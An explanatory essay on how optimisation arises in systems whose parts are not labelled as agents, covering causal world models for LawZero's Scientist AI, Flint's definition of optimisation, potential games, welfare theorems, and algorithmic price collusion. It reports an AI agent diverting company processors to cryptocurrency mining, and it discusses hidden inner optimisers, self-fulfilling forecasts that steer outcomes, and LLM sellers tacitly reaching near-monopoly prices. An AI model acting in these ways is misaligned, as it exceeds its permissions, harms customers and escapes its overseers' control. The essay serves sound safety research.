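# Distributed optimisation in systems whose parts are not labelled as agents

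## What labelling agents in a world model is meant to achieve

A world model is a description of how some part of the world works, precise enough for a computer to make predictions from it. A model of a farming country's economy, for example, might have variables for rainfall, the size of the harvest, the stock in each warehouse, the price of grain in each town, and what every farmer, merchant and official decides to do. Its builders label each person's decisions as the work of an agent, which roughly means something that acts for a goal. They leave the price of grain unlabelled because it is only a number that results from other people's bargaining.

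Those marks are all reasonable, but when a harvest fails, prices rise, households eat less bread, merchants import grain and the shortage eases, quite possibly without anyone in the country trying to ease it. This is an example of distributed optimisation, in which several parts interact and together push the world towards a particular outcome, with no single part being the source of the push. Markets do this, and so do evolving populations, institutions and some ordinary arrangements of physical variables.

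People hope to make AI systems safer by labelling the agents in their world models. If an AI system stored its knowledge of the world as named variables, people could find whatever in it acts towards a goal, then label and monitor those variables one at a time. How much safety this per-agent labelling could provide depends on how much optimisation happens outside the labelled variables.

### Causes, interventions and things nobody observes

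The natural carrier for such labels is a causal model: variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how each one depends on its direct causes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a version that suits the grain country. Each variable has a finite set of parents, some random noise of its own, and a mechanism, which is a function that turns parents and noise into a value. For the price in one town this might read

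price = f(harvest, warehouse stocks, imports, noise)

and the harvest would have its own equation, with rainfall and the area sown among its parents.

The arrows in a causal model matter for predicting what an action would do. An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside. A visitor who sees a high price in the market has reason to think the harvest was poor. If the government fixes the same price by decree, the price is no evidence about the harvest, though it will still affect how much farmers sow next spring. Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model can distinguish these situations, because it represents the decree by removing the arrows into the price and keeping the arrows out of it.

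Much of what such a model needs is latent, meaning that the model uses it to explain observations but nobody observes it directly. Examples include secret stockpiles and motives. According to Bengio and colleagues, one can at best infer the probability of agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs.

### From a ball in a valley to an agent

Asking what agent labels miss requires a definition of optimisation that does not presuppose an agent. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) provides one. It defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set (the "basin of attraction"), and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if it is flicked sideways as it rolls. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because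 nudging one changes where they all stop. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

Another of Flint's examples is a few lines of code that find the square root of two by repeatedly stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it works its way back to 1.414, which is unusual for software. The program does this only from a limited range of guesses, although Flint lets the first guess be any number. With the step size in the code, a small negative guess leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess above about 22 runs off towards infinity.

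If we add a robot to the valley to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with more disturbances. For example, if someone puts up a fence halfway down, the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. The robot also adds a property Flint calls retargetability. Changing a few bits in its memory would make the same machinery carry the ball to the highest point instead. Without the robot, no change that small would make the ball roll anywhere new.

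Unlike the robot, a tree has no part that one can point to as the optimiser, though it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling and can send up a new trunk after somebody saws it off at the base. Flint considers the DNA for this role and rejects it, because DNA does nothing without the cell and the cell does little without the tree. For Flint, asking which part is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The useful question is whether the whole is an optimising system. This makes it awkward to label parts of a world model as agents, because the property Flint describes belongs to the whole system.

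Flint acknowledges that the definition is close to what mathematicians call an attractor. It also fits badly with a program that finds a minimum by algebra in a single step, which most people would call optimisation although nothing converges over time. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, notes in *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition yet. Flint's is still good enough for sorting the cases that follow.

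An agent, more narrowly, is a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. The ball is not an agent, because it would still roll to the bottom of the valley if a grinder stood there. A merchant who learns that the next town confiscates grain, however, sends the carts elsewhere. There is a formal test based on this idea, but its result for a variable like a price is not obvious in advance. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal explains or predicts what a system does. The merchant's goal-directedness is high if an observer who knows the week's prices and the goal "sell where the grain price is highest" can usually predict the next destination.

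Other authors define agency differently. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base it on three "pillars", each a matter of degree: the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, meaning a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has such a preference. A classifier trained in the ordinary way has none, but it acquires one if its designers give one class double weight. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) also offers a numerical score. If one move in a hundred is good at each turn of a game of Go, and a win takes about a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01 to the power 100, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, about 660 bits, is the player's score. It measures how hard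 a goal the system can reach, not whether the system would adapt if its moves had other effects.

### A design with sentences for variables

A concrete example is the Scientist AI, which the non-profit LawZero is trying to build. LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes in *Introducing LawZero* that the aim is an AI that studies people as a psychologist does, and that a psychologist "can study a sociopath without acting like one". In the 2025 outline by Bengio and colleagues, the system consists of a world model, which proposes causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to compute the probability of any answer to any question.

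The design is relevant to labels because each variable is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Bengio explains that in older probabilistic models, an observed variable gets its meaning from the examples people supply for it. In this design the meaning comes from the variable's text, so one can ask about things that never appeared in the data, provided that language generalises as well as Bengio expects. Bengio concedes that the meaning of a latent sentence might drift during training away from what a reader would take it to mean.

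Before training, the data go through a step called contextualisation. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said something. Suppose a merchant writes in a letter on 3 May that the harvest has failed. The dataset records as a fact that the merchant wrote this, and the 2026 design requires the system to include "the harvest has failed" among its latent explanations of the letter. It may also include others, such as what the merchant stood to gain.

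The model has to include the merchant's motive, because a forecaster that knew nothing of merchants' goals would misjudge the harvest. Suppose, with invented figures, that harvests fail one year in ten and that the merchant reports a failure nine times in ten when there is one. A merchant with an empty warehouse has no reason to lie and reports a failure only 2% of the time when the harvest is good, so the letter raises the probability of a failed harvest from 10% to about 83%. A merchant with a full warehouse gains from a scare and raises a false alarm in 30% of good harvests, so the same letter raises the probability to only 25%.

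When the system answers a question, a component called the Explainer proposes a handful of latent sentences relevant to it. The main component, the Predictor, judges how probable they are and averages over several such sets. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe this as a bottleneck because predictions must pass through a causal model that people can inspect, which they expect to make goals "harder to hide". The bottleneck is a little looser in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, where the Predictor can also return a quick estimate without an explanation. The system has not yet been fully built. For instance, the paper lists requirements for contextualisation but does not specify an algorithm.

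### What the labels would be for

LawZero's case for the safety of this design rests mainly on how the Predictor is trained and does not depend on labelling each agent. The design does suggest such labels, though, because once every variable has a readable name, it is easy to add the statement "this variable is the decision of an agent".

One use of labels would be to let an auditor look up the agents behind an answer and read what each is supposed to want. Bengio and colleagues expect part of this to be possible without labels, because an explanation that involves an agent should appear in the Explainer's sentences, at least where the model can put the knowledge into words. With labels, the auditor would not have to recognise agents from the text, which is easy for "the merchant wants to sell" but much harder when forty sentences about stocks, shipping times and credit together amount to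 a plan.

Labelling agents would also let us ask questions about them. For example, we could ask how likely it is that a certain trading company intends to corner the market, then intervene in the model to predict what would happen to bread prices if it did not.

Labelling agents could also help to exclude questions about them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a safe public version of the Scientist AI may need only two restrictions: users could ask only in the register reserved for facts, and they could not ask about the behaviour of agents, for example what an expert chemist would do in their place to make a drug. Another copy of the system would filter the questions, and it would need something close to a label to identify those about agents. "What will this merchant do in May?" is plainly about an agent. "What will grain cost in May?" would pass a filter that relied on labels, because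 the price is not labelled as an agent, although the answer depends on what thousands of merchants, farmers and households will do.

Labelling the whole model by hand, as the builders of the grain economy did, would also be impractical. There are so many possible sentences that Bengio and colleagues treat a causal model as a program that produces the equation for a variable on request, rather than as a list of equations. The system would have to work out each label on request too, with some probability of error. If an explanation contained no marked agent, that would show only that no agent appeared among the few sentences the Explainer sampled.

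### Optimisation in the market and optimisation in the forecaster

Optimisation can happen in the world that a model describes or in the computation that produces the model's answers. In a grain market, for example, merchants plan, and prices draw grain towards towns that are short of food. A correct model of the market has to include this optimisation, or its forecasts will be bad. Optimisation in the computation is what worries people about AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the contrast as one between predicting agents and being an agent.

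Forecasts of grain shortages show how a computation might cross the line. Suppose the system publishes its estimate of the chance of a shortage next month. If it publishes 10%, households shop as usual and the chance really is 10%. If it publishes 80%, they hoard, and the chance really is 80%. Both forecasts are accurate once published. In the notation of the 2026 paper, a consistent forecast q is one for which

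q = Q(shortage | context, do(publish q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" stands for an intervention. Here the equation has two solutions, and accuracy alone does not choose between them. A forecaster that settled on 80% because it preferred the world with the shortage would be steering the country while telling it nothing false. Bengio and colleagues want to take that choice away from the Predictor and give it to separate program code with written criteria that people can audit.

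LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls hidden goal-seeking implicit agency, and contrasts it with the explicit agency of a program that somebody has deliberately set to loop until a task is done. In its most striking example, researchers at Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. The case shows that unplanned goal-seeking occurs outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about a forecaster like the Predictor, because Alibaba's system was built to act, and its behaviour alone does not reveal where in the computation the goal lay.

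Labels on the variables of a world model apply directly to the market but only indirectly to the forecaster, since a goal buried in the weights of a neural network is not a named variable. Bengio and colleagues accept that training might produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal while giving coherent explanations. They argue that, to be dangerous, it would have to leave some trace of an agent in those explanations or maintain a coordinated pattern of wrong estimates on safety questions. A label might catch the trace, but other methods are needed to find the pattern of wrong estimates, which would carry no label.

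The system might come to explain its data with a theory that includes a hidden schemer, an actor who does not exist but whose supposed plans influence the system's answers. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues considered this unlikely because longer theories start with a lower probability. Ten extra bits of description lower it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but a modest run of observations that the schemer seemed to explain better would offset that. Labelling agents would help somewhat here, because a schemer of this sort is at least a variable in the model and so can be labelled.

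### With agents inside, and without

Within the described world, optimisation can slip past correct labels in two situations, and they call for different remedies.

In one case, the parts are agents, but they form a whole with a different goal. Suppose the grain country has a public grain board. Its officials want promotion, a quiet life or a job near home, and the model correctly labels each of them as an agent with that goal. Meanwhile, the board enlarges its reserves and budget year after year, and restores them whenever a minister cuts them. This can happen without any official wanting it, and no label lists enlarging the board as a goal. An auditor who reads the labels learns what each official wants, and could in principle go on to ask what the officials do in combination or whether the board should have its own label.

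In the other situation, none of the parts is an agent. A model of Flint's tree would have variables for soil moisture, sap flow and leaf area, none of which would be labelled as an agent, yet the tree grows back after being cut. There are no individual goals to combine and no obvious group to label. To find the optimisation, someone has to disturb the system, or simulate a disturbance in the model, and see which states the variables jointly return to.

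## How markets optimise quantities that no trader pursues

The parts of a market are agents, as they are in the grain board, but labelling every one correctly may not reveal what outcome the market as a whole is moving towards. Some cases in game theory are simple enough to check by hand, because we can write down the quantity that the participants jointly optimise and track how it changes with each move.

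### Four drivers and two roads

Suppose four drivers go to the same town every morning and can choose between two roads. Road A is short but narrow, and takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Road B is wide but long, and always takes 4.5 minutes. Each driver cares only about making their own trip quick.

All four drivers take road A, because even the fourth spends 4 minutes there instead of 4.5 on the other road. Their trips add up to 16 minutes. With two drivers on each road, the total would be 2 + 2 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 13 minutes, so the drivers do not minimise total travel time.

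They do minimise something else, which the economist Robert Rosenthal identified in 1973. Imagine the drivers on each road joining it one after another, and write down how long the road takes at the moment each one joins. The sum of these times over both roads is

Φ = [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(n)] + [b(1) + b(2) + … + b(m)]

where n drivers are on road A, m are on road B, and a(k) and b(k) are the times the roads take with k drivers on them.

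| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Φ | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 16 |

Φ falls each time a driver moves to road A, but total travel time starts to rise again after the second move. When a driver switches from B to A, B's sum loses its last term, which is the time the driver used to spend, and A's sum gains a new last term, which is the time the driver will now spend. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in that driver's own travel time, whatever the roads are like and however many people use them. The fourth driver saves half a minute by switching, so Φ drops from 10.5 to 10. The switch also adds a minute to the trip of each of the three drivers already on A. Φ leaves out these delays, but total travel time includes them and rises by 2.5 minutes.

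A potential function is a quantity that changes in step with every participant's private gain or loss. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied the class of games that have such a function, which they called potential games. If there are finitely many arrangements and each selfish move lowers the potential, then people who make such moves one at a time must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which nobody can gain by changing alone.

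The four drivers form an optimising system in Alex Flint's sense. They reach the same arrangement from any starting point, and if the police send two of them to road B one morning, they drift back to it. Yet none of them computes Φ or has any reason to care about it. The label "wants a quick trip" is right for each driver, but an auditor who added up the four labels would probably conclude, wrongly, that the group minimises total travel time.

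A toll can change what the group minimises even though each driver still just wants a quick, cheap trip. *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) describes charges named after the economist Arthur Pigou, under which whoever causes a harm pays for the total extra damage to everyone. Here, each driver on A would pay the equivalent of one minute for every other driver on that road. With k drivers on A, each one bears k minutes of driving and k − 1 minutes' worth of toll, or 2k − 1 in total. The first k odd numbers add up to k², which is the total time that k drivers spend on road A, so the new potential is total travel time. Two drivers settle on each road, since a third driver on A would bear 5 instead of 4.5.

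Some groups have no potential. Suppose a smuggler and a customs officer choose between the same two roads, and the officer wants to meet the smuggler, who wants to avoid him. The smuggler gains by switching when they are on the same road, and the officer gains by switching when they are on different roads. Their choices therefore repeat in a cycle, and no quantity can fall at every switch and still return to its starting value. The drivers' game has a potential because the drivers' effects on one another are symmetrical, with each driver on A slowing every other driver there by one minute.

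The potential guarantees that the drivers will settle if they switch roads one at a time, or at least gradually, but not if they all switch together. If road B took 2.5 minutes and all four drivers started there, each would see that road A was empty, and all four might switch at the same time. They would then each need 4 minutes, and might all switch back the next day.

### What a competitive market maximises

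A grain market has many goods, and its prices move with what people buy. Such a market is in competitive equilibrium when no good is in short supply and everyone is doing as well as they can, taking the prices as given. By the first welfare theorem, nobody can then be made better off without making someone else worse off, a condition known as Pareto efficiency.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that there is a competitive market for everything people care about, which rules out unpriced harms like the delays on road A, and that nobody is large enough to influence prices. The second is that people's preferences are "locally non-satiated", meaning that they would always prefer some small change in what they have. Hammond notes that without the second assumption, one can still prove the weaker result that no rearrangement would make everybody better off at once.

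The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other arrangement would make one household better off and none worse off. At current prices, the better-off household's new goods must cost more than its income, or it would have bought them already. Every other household's new goods must cost at least its income, or it could have afforded something slightly better than what it chose. Together, the households' new goods would therefore cost more than everything the country owns and earns. But firms already make the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the country could not produce these goods.

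Pareto efficiency is a modest standard, which an allocation can meet even if people starve. Hammond gives the example of a dictator who leaves a group of slaves just enough to stay alive. This is efficient if nothing could make the dictator better off and no slave could gain except at someone else's expense.

A stronger result comes closer to naming a goal for the market. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility,

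α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

within the limits of what the country can produce. This requires further assumptions, including that extra goods bring each person no more satisfaction than earlier ones did and that firms do not become more productive as they grow. Each person's weight α is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is how much an extra coin would be worth to them.

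These weights follow from how households buy a single good. A household buys grain until the last sack gives it as much utility as spending the same money elsewhere, so its marginal utility of grain equals the price times its marginal utility of a coin. Dividing each household's utility by its marginal utility of a coin makes the last sack worth the same amount, the price, in every household. Moving a sack from one household to another therefore cannot increase the weighted sum.

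Suppose that a merchant spends 1,000 coins a year and a labourer spends 100, and that each person's utility is the logarithm of their spending. An extra coin is worth 1/1,000 to the merchant and 1/100 to the labourer, so the merchant's utility counts ten times as much as the labourer's. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short note on Negishi's paper, concludes that the greatest weight goes to the desires of those who need least. No trader has this objective, and few people would choose it.

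The objective is also odd because its weights come from the equilibrium itself. If a flood ruins the labourer, the labourer's weight falls and the market maximises a different sum. The drivers' potential falls with every move, but Negishi's result describes only the end point. It does not show that prices would return to equilibrium after a disturbance, as they would have to if the market were an optimising system.

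The standard theory explains little about who moves prices. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) adds a fictitious "market participant" to the consumers and firms in its proof that an equilibrium exists. This participant chooses prices to maximise the value of excess demand, the amount people want to buy minus the amount on offer, and so would raise the price of anything scarce and lower the price of anything in surplus. This is the ordinary law of supply and demand expressed as a goal. The proof therefore provides an objective for whatever raises the price of grain in a shortage, although no actual person holds that objective.

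### Why a market is not one large trader

Labelling the whole market as one agent with a single utility function does not reliably solve the labelling problem. Economists often do this when they treat a country's consumers as one "representative agent", but several results from the 1970s show that it can fail badly. In *Market Excess Demand Functions*, Sonnenschein (1972) proved that, within some range of prices, the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial, even though every individual is a sensible consumer.

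Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel extended the result. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists the only three properties that are sure to survive when one adds up the demands of many textbook consumers. Total excess demand changes without jumps as prices change. Its total value is zero, since people spend what they have. Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price leaves it unchanged. Debreu proved that for any function with these properties, one can invent a population of well-behaved consumers that produces it, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero.

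Suppose the supply of grain equals demand at prices of 2, 5 and 9. If the price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand, it will return to 2 or 9 after a small disturbance but move further away from 5. Where the market settles then depends on its history. With three or more goods, prices may cycle forever. Consumers as a group can also choose one bundle of goods when a second is available and later choose the second when the first is available, an inconsistency that textbook theory rules out for individuals.

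These results concern what is possible for some population, so they are not evidence that real grain markets misbehave. Kirman suggests that differences between people may help make the total more orderly. *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958) shows that a community utility function does exist if everyone's income is fixed and their utility functions have a regular form in which doubling all quantities multiplies utility by a constant factor. In a farming country, however, incomes are not fixed, because a farmer's income depends on the price of grain.

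A representative agent's preferences can be a misleading guide to what people want, even when the agent fits the market's choices perfectly. Kirman reports an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another, while everyone it represents has the opposite preference. An auditor who relied on the representative's utility function would recommend a policy that all of them oppose.

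In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) looked for a representative agent whose utility function belongs to the same family as those of the people represented, and whose utility from the average allocation equals their average utility. They found that when people have their own separate goods, such an agent exists only if utility increases linearly with the amount of each good. This rules out logarithmic utility and most other forms that economists use.

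The single label leaves out how goods are divided among households, as a made-up example shows. Three households own grain and salt, which trade one sack for one. The first likes grain best and rates its stores as grain × grain × salt. The second likes salt best and uses grain × salt × salt. The third uses grain × salt. In one version, the third household owns 30 sacks of each good and the others own next to nothing. In the other, the third household owns next to nothing, the first has 20 sacks of grain and 10 of salt, and the second has 10 of grain and 20 of salt. Both versions have the same price and the same totals, and nobody wants to trade in either.

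A foreign ship now offers 31 sacks of salt for 15 of grain. If the third household owns everything, it accepts, because 15 × 61 = 915 is more than 30 × 30 = 900. In the other version, no way of sharing out the deal suits both owners. Each starts with a score of 4,000, and if the first stays at 4,000, the second can reach at most about 3,330. The trade therefore goes ahead in one version but not the other, although the market has the same price and stocks in both. No utility function over the country's total stocks can fit both choices, because they depend on a hidden internal state, which is who owns what.

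Even if we define the market's utility over who owns what instead of over totals, the market can still pass up free gains. Suppose one offer would take a sack of grain from the first household and give two sacks of salt to the second, while another would give the first household three sacks of grain and take two sacks of salt from the second. Each household vetoes the offer that would take something from it. If they had accepted both, the first household would have gained two sacks of grain and the second would have lost nothing. With stakes this small relative to what it owned, a single agent with a single utility function would have taken at least one of the offers.

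The two households could instead agree to accept both offers and have the first give the second one sack of grain, leaving each a sack better off. If they can always make such side deals and agree on a fair split, the group stops wasting gains and looks much more like one agent. That assumption seems reasonable for two neighbours who trust each other, but much less so for thousands of strangers who meet only through a price. Whether a market behaves as one agent therefore depends partly on which agreements its members can make and enforce, and labels describing each member's goal would not include that information. Committees have a related problem when their members vote.

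### Two programs that learn to charge high prices

In simulated markets with two sellers, researchers can measure the difference between what each seller is built to do and what the market as a whole does. The best-known experiment is by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020). In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt it and ran it with 1,024 pairs of sellers.

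Each seller is a simple learning program with 15 possible prices. It remembers only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price it might charge next, it keeps an estimate of its long-run profit, 3,375 numbers in all. After every round it updates one of them by the rule

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

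This method is called Q-learning. The program tries many prices at random at first, then gradually settles on the one with the highest estimate. The rule does not include the other seller's profit.

If each seller chose its best price for a single round, expecting the other to do the same, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93, as would a cartel. The trained pairs, which exchanged no messages, ended up at roughly 1.78 on average, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Under the experiment's demand formula, two sellers who both held that price would each earn about 0.32 per round, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

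The high price also survives disturbance. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round, the other seller cut its price too, and then both prices rose again. In the 2026 replication, 1,006 of the 1,024 pairs returned to their earlier pattern, after about five rounds on average. In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 situations led back to the same resting pattern. This is close to an ideal example of Flint's definition, because the target is small and its basin of attraction includes every situation.

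Each of these programs contains an instruction to maximise its own profit and a table of 3,375 estimates. To test whether the high price was stored in that table, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired sellers that had trained with different partners. The average markup fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop when they swapped partners but left the learning on. The sellers' gain over competitive profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the maximum, then partly recovered as the new partners adapted to each other.

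A regulator who tested a seller's pricing program against an unfamiliar one might judge it nearly competitive, and then see it charge high prices with its usual partner. But in experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe, programs that could remember only their own last price kept their prices high with new partners too. How much a regulator can learn from a single program depends on whether its behaviour is tailored to a particular partner, and the regulator cannot tell this from the program's stated goal.

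### Collusion or poor learning?

Calvano and colleagues explained the high prices as a scheme of reward and punishment. If one program undercuts the other, the other retaliates, so undercutting is unprofitable. That would make the two programs something like a real cartel. Sceptics have answered that some of these prices may come from poor learning, because the programs never learn that a lower price would earn more.

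The sceptics have good evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a study by Asker and colleagues of sellers that consider only the current round. Prices fell to the competitive level when these sellers also updated their estimates for the prices they had not charged, by working out what each would have earned. Hansen and colleagues got high prices from even simpler programs, which cannot punish anyone because they have no memory of the other seller's prices.

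In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues replied that high prices can reflect genuine collusion or be spurious, for example when a program starts with estimates that are far too optimistic. They classed the prices in their 2020 experiment as genuine collusion because the sellers responded to a price cut with a price war and because the result depended on how much the sellers valued future profits.

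The 2026 replication undermines the argument from price wars. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its price sharply, just as it did when undercut. They also calculated the best response to each trained seller. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which matches the original finding. But a better-planned departure from the usual price would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one seller could have gained by changing its behaviour. The punishment therefore deters one-round price cuts but not more profitable deviations, which the sellers never try.

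One weakness is that most of these pairs trained for a fixed number of rounds with regular restarts, unlike the original pairs. The researchers repeated the tests under the original conditions with only five pairs. Calvano and colleagues had also reported that about half of their runs reached an equilibrium on the path the sellers followed.

Poor learning convincingly explains at least part of the high prices. This matters for competition law and for what might bring prices down, since a better learner would presumably discover that cutting its price is profitable. It matters less for whether labelling the sellers is enough. The two programs reliably return to a price close to a monopolist's, whether they sustain it through threats or because neither has discovered the profitable cut, and neither program contains that price as a goal.

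### Language models as sellers

Poor learning is a weaker objection when the sellers are language models, which do not need millions of practice rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same kind of market. Each firm had its own model, which saw all past prices and its own sales but not the formula for demand. The researchers instructed each model in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation or price wars, or that its competitor was a computer. The models could communicate only through the prices they set.

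The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, which differed by a few lines. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were higher under the first version, and the two firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, the results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms used different pricing agents.

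These models write out their reasoning, so researchers can inspect it as well as the prices. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, the models wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier point, replaced what a model had written with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and let the simulation continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. The researchers could not say what in the models' training had made them cautious about price wars.

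An auditor would therefore learn something useful from reading one model's reasoning, and more than from one Q-learning table. These sellers had never trained together, so each seems to have been cautious already, and two cautious sellers are enough to keep prices up. But the caution does not look like a plan to fix prices, because any shopkeeper might sensibly worry about a price war. The instructions look equally innocent. To see that customers are paying nearly a monopoly price, the auditor has to look at both sellers and know the price that competition would have produced.

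Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to sell, and ended up splitting the products between them without being told to. Someone who looked at only one of those sellers might take it for a specialist.

### A market built to solve problems

Some designers build markets to get this kind of optimisation. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) set up an economy of language-model agents, each of which can do only part of a task. For mathematics problems, some agents plan, some carry out steps and some check the work, and each can write only short passages. The agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts.

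At each step, the agents that can help, according to their prompts, bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, and the agent acting when the task earns a reward collects it. Suppose a planner bids 2, then an executor bids 5, then a checker bids 7 and earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5, the executor pays 5 and receives 7, and the checker pays 7 and receives 10, so all three profit. If the plan is so bad that nobody bids to continue, the planner loses its 2. The payments therefore pass credit for success back to the agents that made it possible, without anyone judging each agent's contribution.

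With one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the group initially solved 15.9% of a standard set of competition mathematics problems. After training, its best run reached 57.0%, above the 51.9% that the same model scores alone and unrestricted. The average across runs was 43.9%, so the market made up for most of the agents' limitations but did not reliably beat a single unrestricted model.

The agents in this economy do even less optimising than the drivers on road A, because each agent's bid is fixed when it enters. The group improves because the system removes agents that go bankrupt and makes slightly altered copies of the rich ones.

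## How natural selection optimises without an agent

Natural selection changes living things much as bankruptcy and copying changed the economy of language-model agents, although nobody set up natural selection. On a hillside of wild grass, some plants might have shallow roots and others deep ones. If the deep-rooted plants leave more offspring because they survive drought better, and offspring usually inherit their parents' kind of roots, deep roots will become more common. The grass as a whole gets better at surviving drought, though no plant has compared the two kinds of root or changed its own.

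Natural selection depends on variation, differential reproduction and inheritance, and achieves little if one is missing. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that firms vary and go bankrupt but cannot copy themselves, because a new subsidiary may have nothing in common with the company that founded it. This would help explain why efficient firms do not take over every industry with copies of themselves. If the essay is right, most of the optimisation in a market comes from traders responding to prices, and little from selection among firms.

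### Shares that behave like probabilities

The replicator equation describes how selection changes the make-up of a population from one generation to the next:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, and x′ᵢ is its share in the next generation. The type's fitness, fᵢ, is the average number of offspring per member. Mean fitness, f̄, is the average of the types' fitnesses, weighted by their shares. A type gains share if its fitness is above the mean and loses share if it is below.

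Suppose half the plants on the hillside have shallow roots and a fitness of 1.0, and half have deep roots and a fitness of 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1, so the deep-rooted share rises to 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or 54.5%, in the next generation. The ratio of deep-rooted to shallow-rooted plants grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations there are about 6.2 deep-rooted plants for each shallow-rooted one, a share of 86%.

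This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, as Shalizi (*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, 2009) and Harper (*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, 2009) independently pointed out. For example, two rival hypotheses might be equally probable at first, and a piece of evidence might have a probability of 0.60 if one is true and 0.50 if the other is.

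| | Deep-rooted grass | The better-supported hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Share: 50% | Prior probability: 50% |
| Success | Fitness: 1.2 | Probability of the evidence if it is true: 0.60 |
| Average | Mean fitness: 1.1 | Overall probability of the evidence: 0.55 |
| After | Share: 54.5% | Revised probability: 54.5% |

Ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 86%. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, just as a type of grass that does not exist cannot gain share. Bayes' rule therefore corresponds to selection alone, and new types must come from another process, such as mutation.

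The mathematical similarity between natural selection and Bayesian updating does not show that an evolving population reasons about its environment. Shalizi claimed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, stresses that not everything that follows the equation is Bayesian updating. The equation describes the shares of any set of quantities that each grow in proportion to their size. For example, it describes how two savings accounts with different interest rates change as shares of their combined balance, although no learning takes place.

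The match between natural selection and Bayes' rule also has technical limits. A type's fitness can depend on the other types' shares of the population, as Akyıldız notes in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), whereas in Bayes' rule the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. Mutation also breaks the match. Iacovacci reports that a population with mutation resembles someone tracking a moving target, who has to allow for the chance that the target has moved since the last observation.

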